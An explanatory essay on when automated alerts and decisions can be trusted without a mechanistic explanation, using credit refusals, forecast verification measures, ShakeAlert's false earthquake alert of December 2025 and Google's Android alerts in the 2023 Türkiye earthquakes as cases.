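# When automated alerts and decisions can be acted on without an explanation of how they were produced

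## Alerts, decisions and the kinds of explanation they can carry

Computers now issue many public warnings and make many decisions about individual people, often with little or no human review. An automated alert is a warning about an event, such as an earthquake or a flood, that a system sends to many people at once. An automated decision, such as a credit refusal or a fraud flag, concerns one person and rests wholly or largely on a computed output. In many of these systems, nobody can fully explain how a given output was produced. How much that matters depends on what the recipient must do with the output and on which of several meanings of "explanation" is intended.

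Automated alerts and decisions can differ in how many people receive them and how long those people have to respond. In California, Oregon and Washington, a phone may display the words "Earthquake Detected! Drop, Cover, Hold On. Protect Yourself." The wording comes from *Be ShakeAlert® Safe*, a US Geological Survey page about the early warning system it runs for those states. Everyone near the expected shaking gets the same text and has seconds to act on it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of insufficient credit standing. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's Swiss legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.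 The refusal went to one person, who had time to ask about it.

Someone who receives an emergency alert on their phone needs to know what is coming, what to do, and whether to believe the sender. *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2026) lists five things a warning should contain: its source, the hazard and its impact, the place, the recommended action and the time. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* lists the same five, and FEMA, the US emergency management agency, adds magnitude and likelihood. None of these lists includes how the sender arrived at the warning. Sutton and colleagues removed the five elements one at a time from wildfire and chemical-release messages and found that the effect of each omission varied with the hazard. They did not test adding a description of the method, so the experiment cannot show that one would be useless. But the sender's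 name already gives readers some basis for deciding whether to believe the warning, because they can consider what the sender has got right or wrong before.

The refused customer, by contrast, needs to know which facts counted against the application, whether those facts are true, and how to get a mistake corrected. The Court of Justice held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Contestation, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, has no real counterpart for somebody who is crouching under a table in response to an alert.

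### Four things called an explanation

A mechanistic account describes how the system got from its inputs to this output, including which sensors registered what and which calculations turned their readings into an alert. A causal account of the event explains why it happened, for example that the ground shook because a fault slipped, without describing the software. A statement of reasons gives a person the grounds offered for a decision, whether or not they describe the computation. Evidence of reliability supports belief in an output without describing how it was produced. The most important evidence of this kind is a track record, which is the measured accuracy of past outputs against what happened.

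A system can offer any of these without the rest. American credit law, for example, requires reasons but not mechanism. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires a lender to disclose the main factors it actually scored, but not to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and can give "age of automobile" as a reason even if the applicant cannot see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan. The applicant does not learn the formula, why owners of old cars might default, or how often the score is right.

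A lottery is the reverse case, because the organisers can publish every step of the draw and still give the loser no reason specific to him. A seismologist can explain an earthquake without seeing the warning system's code, and her explanation is the same whether or not the system issued an alert.

Evidence that a system is reliable can also be enough without an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. That record would justify using the system, even though it would not explain any individual landing. Accurate prediction does not require a correct understanding of causes. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well but was wrong about how they moved.

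The line between mechanism and reasons is less sharp than it appears in these examples. Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. In practice, they ask only that it answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. An outsider can often answer these questions without knowing how the system works internally, by changing one input, running the system again and comparing the results. Courts do not require an account of the signals in a human decision-maker's neurons either. Two ways of answering such questions are feature attribution, which divides an output among the inputs, and counterfactual explanation, which states what would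 have had to differ for the output to change.

Explaining a decision requires stored inputs, and raw data such as pixels must be translated into terms a person can use. The explanation must also agree with the model it describes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend treating the explanation system as separate from the model and checking whether its predictions match the model's when the inputs change slightly. Without a check like this, a lender could give plausible reasons that had little to do with the refusal.

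### Why a model is opaque

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The calculation may have so many interacting parts that even its makers cannot trace which ones mattered. Its owner may keep the formula secret, for example as a trade secret. Or the recipient may lack the training to follow an account that a specialist would find clear. Each cause needs a different remedy. Publishing the formula ends the secrecy but does not make a complex calculation easier to trace. A plain-language summary helps a layperson but cannot explain what the engineers themselves do not understand.

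A single system can also present more than one obstacle. Kuglitsch and colleagues observe in the earth science magazine Eos (2024) that complexity makes the causes of a failure hard to find. They also complain that Google had disclosed little about how its earthquake alerts for Android phones worked or performed, and contrast Google's system with ShakeAlert, which is far more open. An outsider facing both problems cannot tell whether a failure arose in training the model, detecting the earthquake or sending the alert.

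Much of the complexity comes from how people now build models. A programmer can write a rule directly, such as "refuse any applicant who has declared bankruptcy", and anyone who can read the rule can apply it. A traditional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses the physics of moving fluids to calculate what happens next. A learned model starts from past cases. Its developers have it make predictions, measure the errors and adjust the numbers inside it, repeatedly, until the errors are small. They end up with a very large set of numbers that nobody chose individually. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* describes how the European weather centre trained its learned forecasting system on weather data going back to 1979.

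A learned model relies on correlations in the data. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, warn that it could produce a forecast that violates physical laws, because those laws do not constrain it. Some learned models are readable, however. McGovern and colleagues note that many early models in operational use were decision trees, flowcharts that an algorithm produced and people could read. Physics-based models, meanwhile, are opaque to most people who use their forecasts. For McGovern and colleagues, trust in a learned model depends not only on understanding how it works but also on experience with it over time and on its documented performance across the extreme events it is meant for.

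### Measuring a track record

Describing a system's performance takes more than one number. For example, an invented flood-warning system ran for 1,000 days, and floods came on 20 of them. The system sent alerts on 64 days, and a flood followed on 16 of those. By subtraction, the rest of the table is 48 false alarms, 4 missed floods and 932 days with neither an alert nor a flood.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
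|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 hits | 48 false alarms | 64 |
| No alert | 4 misses | 932 correct negatives | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) hosts a standard guide to checking forecasts, WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, which defines these measures among many others:

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
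|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | What share of floods had an alert? | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| False alarm ratio | What share of alerts had no flood? | 48 / 64 | 75% |
| False alarm rate | What share of flood-free days had an alert? | 48 / 980 | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | What share of all days did the system get right? | 948 / 1,000 | 94.8% |

So the operator and a critic can both be right when one says that the system caught four in five floods and the other says that three in four alerts were wrong. The names of the two false alarm measures are also easy to confuse. The same 48 mistakes give a false alarm *rate* of under 5%, which is their share of the many days without a flood, and a false alarm *ratio* of 75%, which is their share of the few alerts.

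Accuracy is the worst guide of the four when events are rare. A system that never sent an alert would be right on 98% of days, compared with the flood system's 94.8%, but would protect nobody. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, describes the case of Sergeant John Finley, who reported in 1884 that his tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct. A critic, Gilbert, replied the same year that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2% correct. Finley's forecasts were still much better than chance. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, whereas random forecasts issued equally often would have been right about two times. The flood system's alerts are also informative, since an alert raises the chance of a flood that day from 2% to 25%. Whether 25% justifies moving the furniture upstairs depends on the action threshold, the probability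 above which acting on a warning is better than ignoring it.

An operator can improve any one of these figures by changing how readily the system sends alerts. Sending more alerts will usually catch more floods but also produce more false alarms. WMO therefore advises reading the hit rate and the false alarm ratio together, and accepts that deliberate over-warning may be right where a miss would be very harmful. A small record also leaves the hit rate uncertain. If a system caught 16 of 20 floods, a standard 95% interval for its long-run hit rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The hit rate also doesn't indicate whether the four missed floods were minor or the worst of the period.

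Some systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, and for these the basic test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 different days. If rain falls on about 30 of them, the forecasts are well calibrated. If it falls on 10, the forecaster has been overstating the risk. No single day can settle the matter, since both rain and sunshine are consistent with 30%. Good calibration is also not enough. A forecaster who announced a 2% chance of flood on each of the 1,000 days above would be perfectly calibrated and would give nobody any help in choosing when to act. A useful forecast has to separate the dangerous days from the others. (WMO calls calibration "reliability", a narrower use of the word than the philosophers' one below.)

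### From a good record to a reason to act

Some philosophers hold that evidence of this kind can justify believing an output even when its mechanism is hidden. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this position for computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to yield truth. Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability: testing the program and its results, checking that they are robust, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a reliable process gives a person defeasible reasons (ones that further evidence can overturn) to act on its outputs.

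Durán gives an example of a high score that is not enough to justify belief. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its performance fell to chance, which suggests that the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that this justifies believing that anyone is a criminal because of their face. He defines a reliable algorithm as one with a propensity to produce outputs that are true most of the time, including on new cases, and a score on one collection of photographs is weak evidence of that. Roughly 39% of the people in the collection were wanted or convicted. The share would be much lower in an ordinary crowd, which would make the false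 alarm ratio higher.

The example also shows that an error rate has different consequences when the output is about a person. A false alarm ratio of 75% in an earthquake system means that people take cover unnecessarily three times for every time they need to. The same ratio in a fraud-detection system means that three of every four people it flags have done nothing wrong, and each of them may face an investigation or lose a payment. People who receive alerts year after year share the system's benefits and errors, but someone wrongly refused because of a score bears the whole of that error, whatever the system's average accuracy. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who support the use of statistical evidence, concede that it cannot establish blame or innocence in a particular decision.

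Decisions about people also often leave poorer records than alerts do. A flood alert can be checked afterwards because the flood either happens or doesn't, regardless of the alert. A lender who turns an applicant away never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid the loan, so the refusals, which most need checking, cannot be checked against an outcome.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that society tends to demand an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. Nobody can use an explanation of an earthquake alert in the seconds before the shaking, though engineers will want one after a false alarm. A refused customer can use reasons immediately, to correct a wrong entry or to complain. But a person who does not know which facts counted may be unable to notice that one is false, and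 so have no reason to suspect an error. Doshi-Velez and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting distrust of the system as a ground for asking. The problem is less serious for some outputs about individuals, such as a recall for a second breast scan. The woman can decide whether to go, and the follow-up will usually show whether the recall was needed.

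## ShakeAlert and the earthquake that did not happen

ShakeAlert detects an earthquake that has already begun and tries to warn people before the strongest shaking reaches them. An earthquake sends out fast, relatively weak P-waves and slower S-waves, which do more of the damage. If sensors near the source pick up the P-waves, an electronic message can reach a town farther away before the S-waves do. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the system with universities and state agencies, and its scientists have published detailed descriptions of the software. But nobody has time to check an alert before it goes out, and on 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert warned people about an earthquake that never happened.

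### From the first wave to the phone

*ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the software that went live in March 2024. About 1,400 seismic stations send continuous readings to four processing centres. A program called EPIC scans those readings for P-waves. Once at least four stations have registered a P-wave, EPIC works out where the earthquake began from the arrival times and estimates its magnitude from the size of the waves. It needs at least one second of readings from one station and half a second from three others (Lux and Henson, 2024, *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier*).

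Two more programs refine the estimate as the earthquake grows. FinDer uses the strongest shaking recorded so far to estimate the length and direction of the break in the fault. GFAST-PGD uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has shifted, and contributes only when the earthquake appears to be very large. The system combines these estimates, then uses equations fitted to past earthquakes to calculate the expected shaking at different distances. A final module publishes a message if the magnitude and expected shaking are high enough.

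ShakeAlert's earliest magnitude estimates are often too high, so for five seconds after the first alert, it warns only places within 100 km of the estimated source. In May 2023, it first estimated an earthquake near Prattville, California, at magnitude 6.4, but five seconds later had reduced the estimate to 5.5. The distance limit kept unnecessary emergency alerts from reaching Sacramento.

Licensed partners then deliver the message to phones. Each channel has a minimum magnitude and a minimum level of expected shaking, measured on the Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI) scale. Magnitude describes the whole earthquake, while intensity describes the shaking at one place. USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026) gives these thresholds:

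| Channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum expected shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts, sent through FEMA | 5.0 | Light (MMI 4) |
| iPhone operating system | 4.5 | Light (MMI 4) |
| Android operating system | 4.5 | Weak (MMI 3) |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | Weak (MMI 3) |

Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026), from the state's emergency services office, gives a different minimum for iPhones, magnitude 5.0.

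For a shallow earthquake in an area with many sensors, the first message goes out about four to six seconds after the earthquake starts. According to McGuire and colleagues, many people receive it within another half-second to five seconds. Wireless Emergency Alerts can be slower, taking between four seconds and tens of seconds in 2019 tests. People then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop, cover and hold on. In the 2022 magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale, California, places with strong shaking (MMI 6) had between 0 and 23 seconds of warning, and places with much more violent shaking (MMI 8) had at most 12 seconds.

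A person cannot review the alert before it goes out because the review would use up the warning time. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), an automatic report on the false alert of December 2025, gives the expected S-wave arrival as about 7 seconds after the message in Carson City, 12 in Reno and 15 in South Lake Tahoe. If the earthquake had been real and a seismologist had spent 15 seconds checking the readings first, the warning would have come too late for all three cities.

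Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that for most other hazards, scientists and emergency managers can discuss a warning before they issue it. ShakeAlert's staff can only check an alert after it has gone out. ShakeAlert's chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, said in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025) that they are on watch around the clock.

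### When an alert is worth acting on

Someone who receives an alert has to choose between taking cover, which may prove unnecessary, and ignoring it, which may prove dangerous. The better choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that damaging shaking will follow the alert.
- C is the cost of taking protective action.
- L is the loss if damaging shaking arrives and the person has done nothing.
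- e is the share of that loss that the action prevents.

Ignoring the alert has an average cost of p × L. Acting has a certain cost of C, plus the part of the loss that protection doesn't prevent, which averages p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is therefore better when

C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × e × L > C, or p > C / (e × L).

The right-hand side of the last expression is the action threshold. Suppose the inconvenience of taking cover counts as a loss of 1 unit, an injury counts as a loss of 50, and taking cover prevents half of the loss from injury. The threshold is then 1 / (0.5 × 50), or 4%. At a 10% chance of damaging shaking, the average loss is 5 units for ignoring the alert and 3.5 for taking cover. At 2%, it is 1 unit for ignoring the alert and 1.5 for taking cover. At 4%, the average losses are equal, so a person could take cover 25 times, need to only once, and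 break even.

The threshold changes greatly with the values chosen. If a serious injury is 5,000 times as bad as a few seconds under a table, the threshold falls to 0.04%. If the alert comes so late that taking cover prevents only a tenth of the original 50-unit loss, it rises to 20%. Some actions are also far more expensive than taking cover. Minson and colleagues give the example of an emergency shutdown at a nuclear power plant, which costs more than $250 million. The same alert may therefore be good enough for a person at a desk to act on, but not for a reactor operator.

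The formula has no term for how the system produced the alert. The recipient needs an estimate of p, which a track record can supply in advance. The phone message includes no probability, so the people who set the alert thresholds partly make the decision for everyone.

### Why a good system sends many false alarms

Minson and colleagues calculated how accurate earthquake alerts could be if a system knew an earthquake's full size and extent the moment it began. No real system can know this, so their results are an upper limit on how accurate systems of this kind could be. The researchers simulated 10 million earthquakes across California, with magnitudes from 4 to 8, and calculated the typical shaking each would cause at a user's location. They then varied the shaking at random around that value, because real shaking commonly differs from it by about a factor of two.

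In one version, damage began at a ground acceleration of 20% of gravity, which corresponds to very strong shaking. The obvious rule, sending an alert whenever the expected shaking is above that level (when the chance of damage is at least 50%), caught only 28% of the damaging earthquakes. Most of the misses were small earthquakes that shook a particular place much harder than expected. Any one small earthquake is unlikely to do this, but small earthquakes are far more common than large ones.

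A lower threshold would catch more of them, at the usual price in false alarms. To compare the rules, Minson and colleagues used the ratio r, which is the preventable loss divided by the cost of acting. In the notation above, r = e × L / C, so the example with a 4% threshold has r = 25. If h is the hit rate and q is the share of alerts that damaging shaking follows, their formula for the net saving can be written as

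saving = h × (1 − 1 / (r × q)).

The saving is a share of the preventable losses that would occur without a warning system. It is positive only if q is greater than the action threshold, 1 / r.

| Send an alert when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | False alarm ratio | Saving if r = 100 | Saving if r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 26% |
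| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 63% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 68% |

Minson and colleagues report the savings of 28% and 80% for r = 100. The other savings and the 84% hit rate follow from their formula. The rule with the most false alarms gives the largest saving in both columns, because missing an earthquake does much more harm than taking cover unnecessarily for a few seconds. The key finding in PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* is that a system with an excellent chance of catching two damaging earthquakes in a decade would probably also give four false warnings. Sarah Minson, the study's lead author, called that "a small price to pay".

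The calculation assumes that alerts arrive in time and that users act on every one, however many previous alerts were false. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found that people who accept alerts at a lower threshold of shaking get longer and more dependable warnings. But McGuire and colleagues say it is not yet well understood whether frequent false alarms make people less willing to respond to earthquake alerts. When USGS tests new software, it therefore checks both how many places with strong shaking get at least ten seconds of warning and how many alerts go to places where the shaking stays weak.

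Most false alarms in these studies involve a real earthquake whose shaking at the user's location is too weak to cause damage. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom call such warnings "precautionary alerts" and look for thresholds that confine most of them to places where people are likely to feel some shaking. Northern Nevada received alerts of this kind in June 2026, after a magnitude 5.6 earthquake more than 180 miles away in California. ShakeAlert at first overestimated the magnitude, so the warning area extended as far as Reno. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, defended the wide margin in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), saying she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered.

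### The false alert of 4 December 2025

The alert of 4 December 2025 was a different kind of error, because there was no earthquake. Shortly after 8 a.m., ShakeAlert issued a message for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Wireless Emergency Alerts, the MyShake app and phone operating systems carried it to phones, some of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, more than 200 miles away. The low alert thresholds help explain why it reached so far. The message predicted weak shaking in Sacramento, 116 miles from the supposed source, which was too little for a Wireless Emergency Alert but enough for MyShake.

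The message told people to drop, cover and hold on. At least one television station, KTVU, reported the earthquake as real. Lyon County, the supposed source, had to ask residents not to call 911, according to 2 News Nevada (2025). USGS was still waiting to hear from phone companies how many people had received the alert.

The staff on watch checked the data after the alert had gone out, concluded that the alert was false and removed the earthquake from the USGS website. USGS also announced on X that it had cancelled the alerts and that there had been no earthquake. These corrections were quick, but they came too late for people who had already taken cover.

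Officials first attributed the alert to ground motion. They said in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* that at least four stations had detected the motion and that they did not yet know its cause. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, said that researchers were checking other stations and might investigate in the field. McGuire was more cautious that day, describing anomalies in the data and saying that scientists were examining whether the software had failed to filter out a false trigger.

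Within about a week, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reported Rowe's preliminary finding that a faulty power system at one Nevada station had contributed to the false alert. Angie Lux, a ShakeAlert scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, said that the station had caused data transmission problems and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations while they investigated. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked the error to federal funding cuts and layoffs. The Interior Department, which oversees USGS, replied that the cause was purely technical.

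Five Democratic members of the House from California also asked for an explanation, sending the USGS director four sets of questions on 10 December (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking when there was none, what safeguards checked unusual readings before an alert went out, how USGS was working with state and local emergency officials, and what criteria determined whether the public received an alert.

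USGS published a fuller account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, on 13 January 2026. The software had treated bad readings from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border as a single earthquake. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres caused three of the bad readings, a broken seismometer caused the fourth, and local noise at a station in a built-up area caused the fifth. Safeguards against such signals had "proved insufficient", and USGS said it was working on changes to how the software recognises and handles false triggers.

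This account also shows why requiring four stations to agree did not prevent the error. The rule is very effective if stations fail independently. For example, if each of four independent stations has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a bad reading at a particular moment, the chance that all four do so together is one in a trillion. But three of the Nevada readings shared a cause, so they were much more likely to go wrong together. There were also two other bad readings, and only one was needed to reach four.

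### What only a later explanation could provide

A full explanation of how the system produced the alert, sent with it, would not have exposed the mistake. Recipients would have read that five stations had registered what looked like a seismic wave, that the readings fitted a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, and that the result was above the alert thresholds. This would have described the calculation correctly and made the alert more convincing. The officials who first said that stations had detected ground motion were relying on much the same account. Investigators had to examine the stations and their communications to find out that most of the readings did not represent any movement.

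ShakeAlert's main steps use equations and rules that seismologists wrote and published, so it was not an opaque model in the usual sense, although the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the false alert as *Incident 1303*. Anyone could have known beforehand that the system needed four stations, but not that these particular faults would coincide and get past the safeguards.

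The general danger of false triggers was known, however. Since April 2023, Lux and Henson had been running a separate version of EPIC with a machine-learning classifier, a model trained to sort signals, to reduce the number of false triggers entering the system. In its January account, USGS does not mention the classifier or say whether it would have rejected the five readings. An explanation of a failure is more useful if it covers this kind of history, because the public can then judge whether the operator was slow to deal with a known weakness.

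The investigation gave engineers specific faults to repair and corrected what officials had said on the first day. It also helps people decide whether they can still rely on the system's earlier record. A record is a good guide to the next alert only if the conditions that produced it still hold. If the communications fault near Reno had gone unrepaired, the chance of another false alert could have been much higher than people would have estimated from six years of experience, and only an investigation could show whether it was.

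An operator whose alerts people must act on without checking should be obliged to explain its failures afterwards, because recipients cannot check the alerts themselves and the operator has the station data and software records to do so. It should cancel a false alert at once, say what it does not yet know, and later publish the cause and the repair. The explanation can wait until after people have acted because it is mainly useful for judging and improving future alerts.

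USGS met part of this standard by cancelling the alert quickly and publishing a cause within six weeks. In its January account, USGS explained why the stations reported shaking, as the representatives had asked. It called the safeguards insufficient but did not describe them, and it did not discuss work with local emergency officials. USGS called the analysis preliminary, and by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a final technical report or confirmed that the promised software changes were in use.

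In March 2026, USGS's automated detection system again reported several earthquakes in California that had not happened, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The reported magnitudes were below the thresholds for phone alerts, and phones did not sound. It is not clear whether these false detections were related to the technical faults of December 2025.

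### The record so far

*Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public count. Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert identified 95 events that it estimated at magnitude 4.5 or more, and 94 of them were real earthquakes. Seven of the 95 counted as false under ShakeAlert's definition because no catalogued earthquake was within 100 km and 30 seconds of the system's estimate. Six of those seven were real earthquakes that the system had mislocated. Three detected earthquakes counted as missed because their estimated locations were more than 100 km off. The system produced no result for four others of magnitude 4.5 or more, all at the edge of its area.

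Officials said the December 2025 alert was the first the public had received for an earthquake that did not happen, which implies that no alert reached phones for the one event in the earlier count that was not a real earthquake. Offshore earthquakes are the more persistent problem because few sensors are near them. Cal OES says about 70% of false and missed alerts come from the Mendocino Triple Junction, off northern California.

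Other counts differ because they measure different things. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists 41 public alerts and 12 missed earthquakes over the same four years. The system mislocated seven of the missed earthquakes and underestimated the magnitude of the other five. According to the same report, Wireless Emergency Alerts often arrived after the shaking had started. Such an alert may count as correct, but it is of little use to someone who needs to take cover before the shaking.

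By December 2025 the MyShake team had counted more than 170 real alerts since 2019. One wholly false alert among that many is an error rate of less than 1%. The action threshold, however, depends on the recipient's chance of dangerous shaking, which is much lower than 99% because a real earthquake often causes only weak shaking where the recipient is. The case for taking cover therefore rests mainly on how little time and effort it takes.

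ShakeAlert also has a much shorter record with the large earthquakes that matter most. In July 2019, while the system was still being tested in Los Angeles County, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest. According to McGuire and colleagues, only about 25–30% of the places with strong shaking could have received a usable warning. None of the places with very strong shaking could have, even if alerts had been delivered instantly. USGS then spent years revising the software and testing it on recordings of large earthquakes, including many from Japan.

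The revised system sent about five million phone alerts for a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino on 5 December 2024, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). Maximum warning times were 5 to 55 seconds before potentially damaging shaking. The system's first estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and put the magnitude at only 5.6. The estimated location was within 10 km of the true position, partly because a spurious reading from one station kept it accurate by chance. Lux, Saunders and colleagues list the handling of spurious triggers among the problems the earthquake revealed. This problem would not appear in a count of hits and misses, which would include the earthquake only as a success.

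## Android phone alerts in the 2023 Türkiye earthquakes

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people in south-east Türkiye. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system was running there and detected both, but it sent its strongest warning to only 469 phones for the first and larger one. Google did not disclose what had gone wrong until July 2025. A missing alert is harder to notice than a false one, because the people who needed it have no message to check. People who received ShakeAlert's false alert in December 2025, by contrast, soon learned that there had been no earthquake.

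### From a motion sensor to an alert

If an Android phone is lying still and its accelerometer, a motion sensor, picks up what may be a P-wave, the phone sends a signal and its approximate location to a Google server (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). A single signal is weak evidence because a slammed door can shake a phone too, so the server checks whether signals from many phones spread as seismic waves would. If they do, it estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and identifies the areas to warn. In California, Oregon and Washington, Android phones deliver ShakeAlert's warnings instead.

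The network needs no seismic stations, so Google can offer alerts in countries that have never paid for stations. Stogaitis says that 250 million people had access to some form of earthquake early warning in 2019 and 2.5 billion had it in 2025, and credits the Android system with much of the increase.

In 2023 the system had two levels of alert, both only for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. Google's *Android early earthquake warnings* describes how they differ. "Be Aware" is for weak or light shaking (MMI 3 or 4) and follows the phone's volume and Do Not Disturb settings. "Take Action" is for moderate or stronger shaking (MMI 5 and above). It overrides Do Not Disturb, turns on the screen and plays a loud sound. If the magnitude estimate rises, the server enlarges the warning areas, and a phone that has already shown Be Aware can then receive Take Action. Which alert a phone shows therefore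 depends heavily on the magnitude estimate.

### 6 February 2023

The first earthquake struck at 04:17 and had a magnitude of 7.8. Google's system estimated it at between 4.5 and 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so the real earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much as one of magnitude 4.9 would have. An earthquake of 4.9 produces moderate shaking only near its source, and the area for Take Action alerts was correspondingly tiny. The BBC gives these figures for the alerts sent that day and for a simulation that Google ran later with a revised algorithm:

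| | Take Action | Be Aware |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, alerts sent | 469 | about 500,000 |
| First earthquake, later simulation | 10 million | 67 million |
| Second earthquake, alerts sent | 8,158 | just under 4 million |

The 10 million people in the simulation were within 98 miles of the epicentre and could have had up to 35 seconds of warning. Many people in the area were asleep, and only the louder alert would have woken them.

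Google told the BBC that every early warning system struggles to tune its algorithms for very large earthquakes, and there is good evidence for this. The fault took almost 80 seconds to finish breaking, and a system that waits for the full magnitude will warn many people too late. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) ran recordings from Turkish seismic stations through EPIC, the program that supplies ShakeAlert's fast early estimates. EPIC also underestimated the magnitude, with a first estimate of 5.6 and a highest estimate of 6.7, though 6.7 is much closer to the actual 7.8 than Google's estimate was.

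The same experiment suggests that the magnitude estimate was only part of the problem. When Marcou and colleagues simulated alerts for everyone expected to feel at least light shaking (MMI 4), almost everyone who experienced very strong shaking (MMI 7 or more) received one. When they raised the threshold to MMI 5, 52% of the people with MMI 7 shaking got no alert, and no one got one in the city of Antakya, where the shaking reached at least MMI 9. Google's alarm uses the MMI 5 threshold, so even with an estimate as good as EPIC's, it might have left a large share of the people in danger with at most a silent notification.

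### Testing the revised algorithm

Google's simulation shows that the phones' signals contained enough information to justify a far larger warning. It is weaker evidence about the next large earthquake, because Google's engineers revised the algorithm after studying this one, and an algorithm adjusted to fit a past event can still do badly on a new one. The simulation also does not show how many unnecessary alarms the revised version would cause in smaller earthquakes.

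Android's alert system was tested again on 23 April 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, west of Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts in the 2025 Marmara Ereğlisi Earthquake* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google staff and affiliates, reports that the system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users. Within 30 km of the epicentre there were only two seismic stations, but 560 phones registered the shaking. The magnitude estimate rose from 4.8 to about 6.0 within 15 seconds. About 90% of the people in the area that felt at least weak shaking could have received a timely and correct alert, with a median warning time of 56 seconds.

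That 90% refers to Be Aware alerts. About 8 million people experienced moderate shaking (MMI 5), for which the system is supposed to send Take Action. Mousavi and colleagues calculate that Take Action could have reached only 117,000 of them, or about 1%, and would have arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the moderate shaking began. The final magnitude estimate was less than 0.2 too low, but this was enough to make the Take Action area too small and leave most of it offshore. Stogaitis had written that people with moderate to strong shaking in the same earthquake had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning, but he did not mention that nearly all of them got the quieter Be Aware alert. Many would have noticed it anyway at 12:49 in the afternoon, but far fewer would have at 04:17, with phones silenced for the night.

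The system also sent no alert for an aftershock two minutes later. It estimated the magnitude at 4.1, while agencies' estimates ranged from 4.7 to 5.9. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that people were handling their phones after the first alert, which would have left fewer phones still enough to act as sensors, a problem seismic stations do not have.

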